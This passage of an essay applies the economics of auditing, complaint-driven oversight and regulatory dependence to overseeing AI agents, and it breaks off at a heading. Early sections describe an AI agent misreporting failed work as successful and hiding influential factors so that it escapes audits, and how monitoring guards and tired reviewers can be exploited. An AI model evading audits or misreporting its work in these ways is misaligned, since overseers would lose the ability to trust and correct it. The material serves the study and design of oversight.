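The agent often knows best where the problems are, so the overseer might use the agent's own report to choose what to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out when this is a good idea. In his model, an investor funds a firm, and only the firm knows how well its project did unless someone pays for an audit. If audits are not random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. In good years, the firm pays a fixed amount without an audit. If it says it cannot pay that amount, an audit establishes what it has, and it pays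 less.

The investor needs to audit only reports of a bad year, since a firm might falsely report one to pay less. A firm has no reason to falsely report a good year, because it would then have to pay in full.

Townsend then showed that checking some of those claims at random can be better than checking all of them. Suppose a firm owes 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, so lying in a good year saves it 60. If an audit always exposes the lie and the penalty is 140, the deterrence condition gives p ≥ 60/200, so the investor has to check only 30% of the firms that report a bad year.

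An AI agent that misreports its work will usually claim that it went well, so overseers need to include work reported as successful in their audits. If they audited only the work that the agent flagged as doubtful, the agent could avoid scrutiny by flagging nothing.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines this problem for language models that report which factors influenced their answers. In simulations of the best possible response, when reporting more factors led to more auditing, the highest-scoring report hid the factors in 26% to 40% of cases, depending on how reports were scored. Truthful reporting was always best when audits did not depend on the report, and it was best in 98.4% of cases when there was a 10% minimum audit rate regardless of the report. An overseer can therefore use an agent's warnings to decide where to focus, provided that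 work without warnings still has a real chance of being audited.

### What a penalty means for an AI system

A village official who fails an audit may have to return the money in front of the neighbors, but an AI system has no money to return, so it is less obvious what F stands for in its case. Audits can still affect its behavior through deterrence or correction.

Deterrence happens before the bad work, when an agent that knows it could be audited works out what it would lose and behaves better. Correction happens afterward, when the overseer finds bad work and changes the system to produce less of it. This does not require the system to know that audits exist.

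In reinforcement learning, the penalty can be a deduction from the reward. Bad work then earns (1 − pd)g − pdF more than proper work on average, where p is the chance of an audit, d is the chance that an audit detects the bad work, g is the gain from bad work that goes undetected, and F is the penalty. Training favors proper work when this difference is negative, which is also the condition that would deter a calculating agent. But training reduces only the kinds of bad work that audits catch, however large the penalty.

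*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested whether frequent small penalties work better in training than rare large ones. Audits covered 2%, 5% or 20% of answers, with penalties of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the audit probability times the penalty was always 1. Two AI judges compared the trained system's answers with those it gave before this stage of training. The trained system's win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 6.5) for a tenfold increase in the audit probability. Each setting had only three training runs.

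The deterrence condition slightly favors frequent audits, because each successful audit also takes away the gain from bad work. With a perfect catch rate, auditing 2% of the work with a penalty of 50 offsets a gain of up to 1.02, while auditing 20% with a penalty of 5 offsets a gain of up to 1.25. A system in training also learns only from penalties that actually occur. If it produces 100 bad answers and audits cover 2% of its work, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 brings a penalty.

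The paper attributes most of the benefit to deterrence, because the extra information from audits improved the win rate by only 1.4 points at an audit rate of 5%. But training applied the penalty, so the system could have improved without anticipating an audit.

#### Can audits deter a system in use?

Once a system is in use, the overseer can respond to a failed audit by retraining it, restricting what it may do or replacing it. Whether the prospect of these consequences changes its behavior depends on the system, and the evidence is mixed. In the experiment on reporting factors, language models almost always chose the most profitable report when a table showed them what each would earn. When they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the earnings themselves, they chose the truth much less often, even where it was the most profitable report.

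*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had AI agents play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pool. Letting players pay to punish one another tends to raise contributions among people, but it did not among the AI agents, whatever the size of the model. But some of the agents punished the players who gave most, so the result is weak evidence about penalties that reliably fall on bad behavior.

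People don't always respond to penalties as the formula predicts either. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), which tests theories of compliance on AI agents, cites a study of daycare centers that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. Late pickups increased because parents treated the fine as a fee for permission to be late. Telling an agent how many points it will lose for breaking a rule could have the same effect.

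When an overseer doesn't know how a system responds to threats, it is safer to plan on correcting the system than on deterring it, but the overseer must be able to tolerate the first failures. *Low stakes alignment* considers a setting where no small number of decisions can do much harm, so developers can keep collecting new examples and retraining. Routine customer refunds fit that description fairly well, but a command that deletes a company's only copy of its records does not, so someone has to review it before it runs.

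### Escalation and the tiring reviewer

A filter, or guard, can spare reviewers some permission prompts by passing on only the actions that look risky. Passing on more actions takes more of the reviewer's attention, though it seems safer.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a threshold, and escalates the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

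Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program, and deliberately included many hard cases. By his own labels, 83 of the 125 needed a person's approval or should not run. Safety rises at first as the guard escalates more decisions to the reviewer, then falls. A guard that escalates very little lets many of the risky actions through itself, but if it escalates everything, the reviewer is exhausted for about half the list and approves most of the risky actions that come later.

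| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a modeling result. Turan assumed the pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people, and the rise and fall follow directly from that assumption. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but real reviewers do. The percentages would be different for another set of actions or a better guard. On these actions, the guard could catch every dangerous one only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

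The model is useful mainly because it shows a mistake developers might make when evaluating a guard. Turan weighted the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. If the reviewer never tires, the best policy under that weighting is to escalate almost everything. A developer who tested the guard alone would therefore choose a policy that does worse once a tired person has to review the escalations.

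The result also depends on the order of the reviews. If the reviewer started with the actions the guard scored as riskiest, adding less risky ones at the end would not reduce the attention the first ones received. In the model, escalating everything would then do no harm, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions. This works for actions that can wait in a queue, but an agent mid-task would have to stop until its action was reviewed.

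#### Disagreement about what is risky

A guard's score is only as good as the definition of risk behind it. Turan had a language model label all 125 actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one who applied rules strictly. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer considered 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

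Because the figure comes from personas rather than people, it is only a rough guide to how much human reviewers would disagree. But the personas disagreed mostly about how much risk to accept, and people differ about that too. For example, whether an agent may install a new software package without asking depends on what its owner stands to lose. An organization has to settle such questions before it can say whether a guard escalates too much or too little.

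### Police patrols and fire alarms

Audits and escalation both require the overseer to go looking for problems. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called this kind of oversight "police patrols" and contrasted it with "fire alarms", procedures that let affected citizens and groups report problems. They argued that the US Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, which leave most of the work of watching government agencies to the people who complain. They were responding to scholars who had accused Congress of neglecting its oversight of those agencies.

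Complaints can also reveal problems that a patrol would not recognize. Laws often have vague goals, and Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of student notes, summarizes the argument that violations of such goals are hard to detect until someone objects. Similarly, a developer may not think to forbid an action by an AI agent until a customer reports the damage it caused.

#### When to believe a complaint

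People who complain have interests of their own. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modeled a legislature that hears from an informed outsider whether a new policy is better or worse than the old one. They identified four conditions that can make the message informative: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone verifies the message, similar interests between the outsider and the legislature, and costly actions that reveal what an informed party knows. One condition may be enough, but the legislature learns nothing from the message if none of them holds.

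Suppose false complaints carry a penalty of 50 and someone verifies 30% of complaints. The average penalty for a false complaint is then 15. If a competitor complains about a company's AI system, the overseer can conclude that the complaint is true or that the competitor stands to gain more than 15 by lying. Checking a few complaints thoroughly can therefore make the unchecked ones more believable.

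Honest complaints can still give a biased picture. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes an analysis by the economist Canice Prendergast, which starts from the fact that people complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit but not when an official wrongly grants one. Similarly, students complain about grades that are too low but not about grades that are too high. If an AI system processed benefit claims and its developers corrected it only after complaints, it would learn to approve too many.

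Complaining too often also makes complaints less effective. Cameron and Gordon discuss a model in which a dissenting judge alerts a higher court to rulings it might want to reverse. A judge with extreme views objects to so many rulings that the higher court stops listening.

#### When nobody complains

Fire alarms work best when harm falls on someone who notices it, knows whom to tell and has enough at stake to report it. In some villages in Olken's experiment, researchers distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the road money, and attendance rose by about 40%. This substantially reduced missing wages but had no effect on missing materials, although materials made up most of the spending. Workers know whether they received their wages, whereas a road with too little gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave it to others to object.

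In other villages, the researchers also handed out anonymous comment forms. These reduced the missing money only when schools distributed them, because village officials tended to pass the forms to their own supporters.

Even people who know they have been wronged often don't complain. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed US shop and restaurant workers for *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*. Employers had violated labor standards for 38% of them. Only 26.5% of those workers complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% (about five in every 1,000 workers surveyed) went to a state or federal agency. Fear of retaliation was one reason workers didn't complain. Workers with a union were about eight times as likely to complain to the government.

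*Complaint-driven regulation* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) reports that worker complaints prompted 78% of inspections by the federal Wage and Hour Division in 2004. Yet *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* found that an industry's compliance with the law explained relatively little of the variation in how often its workers complained. An inspector who follows complaints will therefore visit many workplaces where people feel able to speak up and miss some where conditions are worse.

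Much of an AI agent's work can go wrong without anyone outside noticing. A security hole harms nobody until an attacker finds it, and a flawed analysis may mislead people who never learn that it was flawed. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may not know that AI was involved. In these cases, the overseer can infer almost nothing from a lack of complaints.

Adding audits everywhere may discourage complaints. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed Olken's data and found that encouraging villagers to take part greatly reduced missing money where no audit was planned, but had no effect where one was. Villagers who expect government auditors may see less reason to watch the accounts themselves. An overseer with few hours for audits should therefore use them on security holes and gravel before wages, which the workers already check.

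## How regulators and legislators come to depend on those they oversee

An overseer who chooses the right things to review still needs the hours, staff and knowledge to review them. A regulator may have too little time for each case, or too few inspectors to visit the firms it regulates. It may let a firm's own employees do the checking. Or a regulator or legislature may keep the decision but rely on material, and sometimes whole draft laws, from people with a stake in the result. In all these situations the overseer keeps formal authority, but much of the real authority moves to someone else.

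### Patent examiners with shrinking hours

US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application. In that time they read it, search for earlier inventions, write objections and answer the applicant's arguments. The Patent Office sets the hours by technical field and pay grade, and each promotion cuts them by roughly 10% to 15%.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used the cuts in review time that come with promotion to measure how having less time affects the same examiner. They tracked about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a group of examiners, so promotion does not bring an examiner better inventions to review.

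| Pay grade | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, percentage points | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

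When patent examiners have about half as much time to review applications, they grant 10 to 19 more of every 100. The average grant rate was 68%. They also search less for earlier inventions and less often reject an application as obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare because it draws on several sources.

Promotion to the senior grades also lets examiners sign decisions without a colleague's review, which might make them more lenient. But this applies only to the last two rows of the table, and the grant rate rises at the earlier promotions too. Bonuses work the same way before and after a promotion, so pay does not explain the pattern either.

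Frakes and Wasserman tested whether examiners grant more patents after promotion because they had wrongly rejected good inventions as juniors. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. After a promotion, fewer of the patents that an examiner granted also succeeded abroad. A review of the pair's later work, published on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, reports that applicants are no more likely to appeal rejections by hurried examiners. Hurried examiners therefore seem to err mostly by granting patents they should have rejected.

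Lack of time leads examiners to grant more patents partly because the law presumes that an application deserves one. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse has to grant the patent. Examiners must also give written grounds for a refusal but need almost no justification for a grant. If applicants had to prove that their inventions were new, lack of time would lead to more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants. Permission prompts for AI agents often have the same bias toward approval, because approving takes one click and refusing means explaining to the agent what to do instead.

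### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A 1992 law allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide 90% of applications on time. The deadline was 12 months for ordinary drugs, later cut to ten, and six months for drugs that might be a major improvement. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News.

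Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, show that drug approvals began to cluster just before the deadline, which they had not done before 1992, and that the cluster shifted when the deadline changed. When the deadline was 12 months, a pending drug's chance of approval in its tenth month was about 0.4 times a baseline rate. After the deadline became ten months, it was 7.8 times that rate.

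In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues first reported that the hurry to meet deadlines had made drugs less safe, and the finding has been disputed since. The FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five severe warnings, but said the FDA's records had also missed many.

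These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so errors of that size matter. If four of the 13 had been wrong, the rate near deadlines would have been 10%.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new severe warning were 3.3 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs late in a review, when the FDA and the company should be settling the label and the plan for managing risks.

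FDA economists rejected this too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say that the study contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations, and that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant once they correct for both. For *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) then used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, of which 11 had been withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 had received new severe warnings. The timing of the review predicted neither the withdrawals nor the warnings. They conclude that nobody could have foreseen these problems from the data available at approval. If so, more time with the same data would not have helped.

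Both sides have a stake in the answer and few cases to work with. Drugs whose reviews last until the deadline may also be harder to review, which would make them look worse even if nobody rushed.

Calendar dates offer a way around that difficulty because a drug's complexity does not depend on the time of year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6% of approvals in the United States, Europe and three Asian countries came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also jumped at the ends of months, and they rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and the week before Lunar New Year in Asia. No regulator had set these deadlines, and officials seem to have been trying to finish pending work before them.

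Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more reports of harm, including hospitalizations and deaths. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not time their applications to get a December decision. The surge was larger in years when the regulator had approved few drugs before December, and drugs from those busy Decembers had even more reports of harm. Reports of harm are a rough measure, since a popular drug attracts more of them, but the result makes it more likely that Carpenter was right about the effect of haste.

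Cohen and colleagues estimate very roughly that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They cannot count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner, so they do not claim that the surges do harm overall. But even a regulator that is too cautious has no good reason to relax its standards only in December. The researchers propose spreading approvals more evenly or re-examining some drugs from busy periods before they go on sale. An overseer of AI agents could similarly record when each approval happened and re-examine those from the busiest hours.

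### Savings institutions without examiners

Patent examiners and drug reviewers at least look at every application. For about two years in the 1980s, much of the American South-West had almost nobody to inspect its savings and loan associations, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing.

The federal office that supervised almost 500 institutions was in Little Rock, Arkansas, until Washington ordered it to move to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the supervision department's 48 employees quit rather than move, and most of those who remained were low-level administrators. Two field agents had to monitor all the institutions, about 250 each. The rules had not changed, but the supervisors now had to rely largely on what the institutions reported about themselves.

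*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared these institutions with similar ones in other districts under the same rules. Those that had lost their examiners made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital to absorb losses. More of them failed, and their failures cost more, partly because the depleted office took longer to close insolvent institutions.

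In 1986, the national board sent 250 examiners and supervisors from other districts to the region for six weeks. That added 1,500 weeks of work, or about three weeks for each institution. Kandrac and Schlusche found that the additional risk-taking stopped after the extra staff arrived.

The regional economy alone does not seem to explain this pattern. Falling oil prices ruined many Texan borrowers in those years, but in a 2018 draft, Kandrac and Schlusche report no such pattern among otherwise similar institutions that had a different supervisor. It also helps that the staff left because of an office move, not because anyone had noticed problems at the institutions.

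This is the clearest case in which adding overseers changed behavior, and it fits the deterrence condition for audits. But the experiment compares normal supervision with almost none, so it can't show how much a supervisor with 48 employees would gain from ten more.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* finds that supervisors pay more attention to the largest banks in their district, so a bank can receive more attention than one of the same size in another district. Banks that received more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, yet grew as fast and earned as much as other banks. This weakens the usual objection that closer supervision only makes banks too cautious.

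### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that an airliner's design meets its safety rules, and it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. The manufacturer pays these authorized representatives, but they act for the FAA when they decide whether part of a design complies.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

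In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released its *Final Committee Report*, written by the Democratic majority's staff. In its announcement, the committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secretive management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but several important facts did not reach the people who needed them:

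- **The pilot test.** Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react to this kind of fault within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had needed more than ten. The committee called Boeing's silence about this inexcusable but, according to Business Jet Traveler, acknowledged that no rule required the company to share it.
- **Internal warnings.** The committee documented several cases in which authorized representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. One representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but did not pass them on, and Boeing did not change the design enough.
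- **The importance of the system.** Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety and played down its novelty. The committee concluded that Boeing did so to avoid closer scrutiny and additional pilot training, as Good Morning America reported.
- **A late change.** During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said that they did not.

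Boeing's classification reduced oversight the most because it helped determine what the FAA examined. An overseer who audits only the work the agent flags as doubtful has the same weakness. The late change shows a different problem, because someone at the FAA had the information but it did not reach the right colleagues.

A single disaster can't show how well delegation works in general. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer. Investigators also examine a design far more closely after a crash than anyone could before it. Stephen Dickson, who then led the FAA, denied that the certification system was broken but accepted that it could improve.

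#### The 2020 law and what followed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who will act for it, and supervisors who interfere with these employees' work face penalties. The FAA may not delegate findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

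These provisions closely match the failures in the MCAS case, but they don't fully protect the representatives, who still have careers at the company. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay.

In November 2019 the FAA also took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. It let Boeing resume part of this task in September 2025, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA regularly compare aircraft it inspected with aircraft Boeing inspected, provided it looks at both groups afterward.

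In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Better disclosure about the design would not have prevented this assembly fault. The FAA responded with more inspections in the factory and a limit on production. Reforms that address one kind of failure can leave an overseer just as dependent on the firm for information about other kinds.

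### Too much to read

A firm can also keep an overseer dependent by telling it too much. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), law professor Wendy Wagner describes "information capture", in which companies gain influence over US regulations by submitting more material than the agency and everyone else can absorb.

When an agency proposes a regulation, anyone may comment. Courts expect the agency to consider every significant comment, and a company that wants to challenge the regulation later may have to show that it raised its objection at this stage. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to include every argument and technical detail. Rules meant to make government open can make its decisions harder to follow, because nothing in administrative law, as Wagner points out, limits the amount of information or ensures that participants can keep up with it.

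The burden falls hardest on small groups that might otherwise warn the agency. A manufacturer already employs people who understand its chemistry, but an environmental group may have to hire someone to read the file. If the group gives up, the agency hears mainly from industry.

Cohen and colleagues note that a drug application can exceed 100,000 pages. At a minute a page, one reader would need about 42 working weeks, almost all of the FDA's 300-day target for an ordinary review. The FDA uses teams and asks for most of this data, so length alone doesn't prove that a company is trying to overwhelm the agency. Information capture is hard to measure for the same reason. The most contentious regulations would attract the longest submissions even if every participant were sincere.

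A page limit, like the word limit on AI critics, would save reading time, but it would also give a firm an excuse to leave out an inconvenient test result. An agency could instead ask for a short statement of the main facts, require the full data behind it, and penalize firms whose statements omit something important. It would then need to check only some of the statements against the data.

### Borrowed bills

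Many American state legislators work part-time. Their sessions are short, and they may have little or no staff to research a subject and draft a law. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that promotes pro-business legislation, offers them model bills, which are finished texts they can introduce with few changes.

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez argues that legislators rely on model bills when they lack the time and resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathize with business. As he explains in a 2014 article for the London School of Economics, he tested this by using leaked ALEC documents to identify the states that enacted ALEC bills in 1995 and the legislators who wrote and sponsored them. The results strongly supported his explanation.

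Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* uses software to compare nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with all state legislation from 1995 to 2013. It estimates that 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws derived from the proposals. Each state averaged about 11 such bills a year, of which fewer than two (roughly 15%) became law.

Two laws a year could be important or trivial, depending on the laws. The software also counted bills that shared a proposal's ideas without its wording, so some matches may be coincidences. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* adds that determining whether interest groups dominate legislation requires comparing model bills with lawmakers' other sources. Legislators also copy laws from other states, and those laws may themselves have started as model bills.

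It is harder to show that limited time and staff cause legislators to introduce ALEC bills. A conservative legislator who introduces one might have written a similar bill with more staff. States with part-time legislatures also differ from other states in many other ways. No one assigned staff to legislatures at random, so this evidence is weaker than the patent or savings-and-loan studies. It does fit Aghion and Tirole's model, with the interest group as the informed agent.

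A model bill saves work, and a busy legislator who shares ALEC's aims may lose little by using one. But a legislator can agree with a bill's purpose and miss a definition that exempts the industry that helped write the bill. Reading a rival group's objections would be an easy safeguard, provided a rival exists and has the money to study the bill.

### Dependence without corruption

People often call all of this regulatory capture, though that term usually suggests a different process. In the classic account that Engstrom (2013) summarizes, a few firms have much to gain from a decision while its costs are spread over a large public, so the firms organize more easily and systematically win. They may offer campaign donations, or a regulator may hope for a job in the industry. Engstrom contrasts this with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which officials gradually come to think like people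 in the industry.

An overseer can depend on a firm without any of these influences. A patent examiner who wants only to grant good patents, and who will never work for an applicant, still approves more applications when time is short. This problem needs a different remedy, because a ban on gifts or a waiting period before officials may join the industry would not give that examiner more time to search.

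In practice, overseers can depend on companies for both information and money. Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their salaries, so the 2020 law tried both to protect them and to improve the flow of information. The FDA raises a related concern because drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on new-drug reviews in 2008. The FDA used the fees to hire reviewers, which should reduce its dependence on companies for analysis, but the fees came with deadlines that limited how long reviews could take.

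Giving overseers more time or staff, with everything else unchanged, is one way to test whether they lack information or want to please the industry. Their decisions should improve in the first case and hardly change in the second. By this test, patents and savings institutions look like cases of dependence. There is no comparable evidence for aircraft or model bills, and experts still disagree about whether time matters in drug regulation.

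### What delegation saves

Defenders of delegation argue that firms know their products best and that governments could not afford to repeat their work. In March 2019, Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that doing all certification in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with that money, the agency would have to recruit many of the engineers from the manufacturers it oversees, and their knowledge of any particular aircraft would soon become outdated.

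The argument is persuasive against checking everything, but it doesn't justify the amount of checking that overseers do now. Some scholars have argued that brief patent examination is sensible because most patents never matter to anyone. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated, according to Jotwell, that more examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million, counting only savings on litigation and the application process. Applicants' fees would pay for the additional examiners. The estimate depends on how many bad patents the added hours would prevent, but it leaves out other benefits, such as lower prices for products that a bad patent would have protected.

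The Patent Office added two hours per application in 2010, after leaving most time allowances almost unchanged since 1976. This was an increase of about 20% for a GS-14 examiner in a simple field such as compound tools, who had about ten hours per application, but less than 5% for a junior examiner who had 45 hours for an application on artificial intelligence.

Savings institutions are an even clearer exception to the claim that checking costs too much. The 250 visiting examiners needed to look at the loans and be able to intervene, but they did not need to know each institution's business as well as its managers did. After the examiners arrived, the institutions stopped taking on the additional risk, so a temporary increase in staff achieved more than one would expect from the number of files they could read.

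The defence fits aviation best, because much of the work is routine and Boeing's engineers do understand it better than the FAA does. But a regulator could have caught the worst problems with MCAS without taking over the routine work. It needed to know that the system had become more powerful, that it relied on one sensor at a time, and that a pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. The FAA could have asked for a single page with these facts and left thousands of other checks to Boeing, as long as the FAA itself decided which systems were critical.

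## How company boards depend on management for information

A company's board has more formal authority over management than any regulator does. It approves the main plans and can dismiss the chief executive officer (CEO). In the 1960s, most US directors worked for the company or had close business ties to it. *Independence Reconceived* (Hill and Nili, 2023) reports that about 85% of public company directors are now independent, meaning that they have no clear ties to the company or its managers. Independence should make it easier for directors to say no to management. But outsiders have to learn about a company from the people who work there, whether they sit on a bank's board, OpenAI's board or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

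### Three hundred hours a year

Independent directors of US public companies spend more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from less than 250 a decade ago, according to a 2025 survey cited in the National Association of Corporate Directors' *Surveys & Benchmarking*. The recruitment firm Spencer Stuart (2024) reported a lower average of 242 hours for public companies and 148 for private ones. A CEO who works 50 hours a week for 48 weeks puts in 2,400 hours, about eight times the 2025 survey's figure, and has a full-time staff as well.

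Before each meeting, managers send the directors a set of papers. At the largest companies covered by Board Intelligence's *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* (2025), the average set is 294 pages. The firm estimates that a director can read at most 30 pages an hour, so reading the whole set would take almost ten hours. It finds that directors spend three or four hours on it. Board Intelligence sells software for preparing board papers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize the problem.

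Directors can also see budgets and internal reports and talk to managers informally, but most of this information comes from management too. Many directors want more of this information. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) reports gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need to judge whether the company could withstand a shock.

### Friendly boards

CEOs supply much of the information that directors would need to overrule them, which gives CEOs a reason to supply less. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models this problem with a board that both advises the CEO and monitors the CEO's decisions. The board does both jobs better when it knows more. CEOs welcome the advice because it improves their choices, but they dislike the monitoring because the board may take a decision away from them.

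In the model, a company has to choose a project, which is represented by a number. The best choice for shareholders, ε, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The CEO would prefer ε − g, where g measures the CEO's bias, and also gets a private benefit b from staying in control. Shareholders lose the square of the distance between the chosen project and ε. The directors can discover ε, but only if they know which set of projects to investigate, because they have time to look into just one. Often only the CEO knows which set that is. The decision then goes as follows:

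1. The CEO tells the board which set of projects matters, or stays silent.
2. The board decides how closely to monitor, which sets its chance π of taking control.
3. If the board takes control, it chooses the project. If not, it advises the CEO, who chooses.

The advice is deliberately vague, because the directors know that the CEO is biased and try to influence the choice. Let σ² be the variance of ε that remains after an informed board gives its advice. Without useful advice, it is 1/12. The board's independence, I, runs from 0 to 1, and more independent directors find it less costly to interfere. An informed board sets π = I(σ² + g²), and an uninformed one sets π = Ig². Sharing information therefore raises the CEO's chance of losing control by Iσ². The CEO shares if:

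(1/12 − σ²) + Iσ²(σ² − b) ≥ 0

Sharing information with the board affects the CEO in two ways. The CEO gets better advice, but the board also monitors more closely. An informed board makes better choices when it takes over, which is worth σ² to the CEO, but the CEO loses b. If b is large enough, the CEO stops sharing information once the board's independence exceeds a certain level.

If g = 0.05 and b = 10, σ² is about 0.016, and the CEO shares information with any board whose independence is 0.42 or less. The table covers cases in which the CEO is the board's only source of information about which projects matter.

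| Independence of the board | Does the CEO share? | Chance that the board takes control | Shareholders' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Yes | 0.77% | 0.018 |
| 1 | No | 0.25% | 0.086 |
| 1, if the CEO had no choice | Yes | 1.84% | 0.018 |

The percentages are small because the model's units are arbitrary. Although the fully independent board is more willing to interfere than the friendlier one, it does so only a third as often, because an uninformed board can correct the CEO's bias but can't find the best project. Shareholders lose almost five times as much under the fully independent board, mostly because the CEO gets no useful advice.

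Shareholders might try to punish a CEO who withholds information. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this would work, because directors who spend so little time at the company may not know what information they need. Another solution is to have different people advise and monitor, as in some European countries, where companies have both a management board and a supervisory board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, greater board independence can hurt shareholders when a company has a single board, but not when it has two.

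In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent usually has little to gain from an informed overseer. The CEO in Adams and Ferreira's model has more to gain, because the board can give useful advice in return for information. An overseer who only approves or rejects work can't use advice to get information from the agent.

### What happened when the rules changed

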